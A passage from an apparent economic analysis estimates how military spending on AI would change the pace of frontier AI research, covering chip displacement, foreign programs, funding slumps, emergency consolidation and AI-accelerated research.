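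Anthropic could afford it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Hutcheson (2026) argued in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* that a shortage of financing was unlikely to hold back frontier computing in the near term. Easier credit is therefore a poor reason to expect military funding to crowd in investment by such a company.

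If the number of chips is fixed, military spending can only move them between users, and the effect depends on who gives them up. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Suppose a military program buys $4 billion of computing, half of it from frontier research and half from other users. If the program does frontier research, r is 1 and c is −0.5, so the frontier still gains. If it analyzes satellite images with an existing model, r is 0 and the frontier loses $2 billion of computing. With B at $300 billion, that loss delays the frontier by two to three days.

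The shortage may not last. In December The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates had raised doubts about demand for Nvidia's chips. If chips become easy to get, displacement shrinks, and extra money buys more research.

### Rivals abroad

An American program may lead other governments to spend more, but the model includes only the first country's spending. Suppose a foreign government responds with $4 billion for its own developers, who spend $30 billion a year. If all of it pays for frontier research and displaces no other spending, the formula puts those developers about seven weeks ahead of where they would otherwise be. The gain is large because their own spending is small. China may be in a similar position. Epoch AI's overview *The finances of AI* notes that the country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

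Seven weeks may still not be enough to move the world's frontier. The best models with downloadable weights, which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a follower that catches up by seven weeks is still behind. It may push the leader to hurry, though, and a smaller lead makes the race between developers more intense.

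Foreign programs can also slow the leader. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, describes a growing number of governments that want AI they control, even if it costs more or works less well. Each needs chips. Ten countries that each train a model slightly behind the frontier use up computing power without bringing the next frontier model closer, unless one of them finds a better method and publishes it.

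### The military as a backstop

The cases above assume that private investment keeps growing. Military money would matter more if private investment fell, and there are reasons to think it could. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI's spending plans also grew between February and July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Epoch AI calculated that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves them more dependent on borrowing or savings.

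Suppose annual private spending on frontier research falls from $300 billion to $150 billion. If it later resumes doubling every nine months, the fall will have delayed it by nine months. A $4 billion military program that pays only for frontier research would recover about ten days of that delay. The full $54.6 billion, spent the same way, would recover about four months. Replacing all the lost spending would take $150 billion a year, nearly three quarters of what the Senate committee proposed for all Pentagon research, development and testing.

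But each military dollar would help civilian AI more in a slump than in a boom. Military projects could use laid-off researchers and idle chips without taking them from civilian projects, so c should no longer be negative. Companies would be short of cash, and a contract could keep a good project going when no lender would fund it. Slower growth in spending would also increase the time gained. If spending doubled only every two years after the fall, the $4 billion would speed up civilian AI by about four weeks.

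The military's choice of what to buy would matter at least as much. Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense* suggests that after a bust, defense organizations may take over basic AI research from companies but tailor it to their own ends. It advises contractors to work on problems where existing models fall short for the military. This focus on military needs could mean a low r. The article also suggests that the US government would probably be unwilling to step in, since federal support for basic science has been declining, and names China, India and the Gulf states as alternatives. A bust could therefore move some frontier research to other countries instead of ending it.

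Bego argues instead that security concerns may put governments under pressure to prop up the market, which could let heavy spending last longer. If investors expect a rescue and therefore fund 2 percent more frontier research, they add $6 billion a year, enough to bring the frontier forward by about eight days, even before any rescue happens. No military money is spent, so m is zero and the model leaves out this effect entirely. The same expectation could also encourage wasteful spending and make an eventual fall worse.

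Frontier research would probably not collapse all at once. OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year to an annual rate of more than $40 billion by August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's cash and credit at the end of September were about twice the payments due over the next 12 months, not counting its revenue. Bego expects a market correction to shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones. Military buyers who mainly want a model good enough to run on a drone might make the same shift, in which case they would not be a backstop for frontier research.

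### Emergency programs

In a war or a similar emergency, a government might spend on AI as the United States once spent on the atomic bomb. Even then, by the formula, a program that added $300 billion, all of it for frontier research and without displacing any, would double the total and gain only one doubling time, or nine months. The government could not buy enough chips for a program of that size in its first year.

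A government could get a larger effect by putting existing chips under one project. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. If a single team's share rose from 15 to 45 percent, its computing would triple. At nine months per doubling, that is worth about 14 months. The 14-month figure is optimistic, because the developers would lose time merging their teams and software, some researchers would leave, and those who stayed would no longer face pressure from competition. It also assumes the government moves chips from serving customers to research.

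This may not speed up civilian frontier AI. If the project kept its best model secret, the most capable model in the world might arrive a year early while the best model available to hospitals and software companies arrives late.

### When AI speeds its own research

Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in its amended share filing that progress inside the company may soon meet the company's own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. A small effect from military funding might seem more important if AI is about to speed up AI research.

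Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that shows how the ingredients combine:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If humans do all the research and a military project takes 2 percent of a developer's researchers, progress slows by about 1.1 percent. If the project instead takes 2 percent of the chips for a classified data center, progress slows by 0.9 percent. But if AI does the research and runs on the same pool of chips, losing 2 percent of them reduces both research labor and computing power, and progress slows by the full 2 percent, about twice as much as when humans do the research.

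Estimates differ on how far this process has gone. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year. Tadepalli argues that the company also had good reason to give its more productive researchers more computing power, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

If the speed of research depends only on how good the current models are, a developer that reaches today's level nine days early also reaches every later level nine days early. The head start stays at nine days even if progress speeds up, whereas in the basic model it shrinks as private spending grows. If the developer also has to wait for new chips, it may lose part of the head start.

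A nine-day lead represents a larger gap in capability when a developer's effective resources double faster. It is worth about 2 percent more resources if they double every nine months, and about 7 percent more if they double every three. A rival would notice the larger gap more, although the next model would still arrive only nine days sooner. A shorter doubling time also makes it harder for new military money to gain nine days. If T fell from nine months to three, the times in the table would fall by two thirds, so the $4 billion program would gain two days in the high case and lose less than half a day in the low one.
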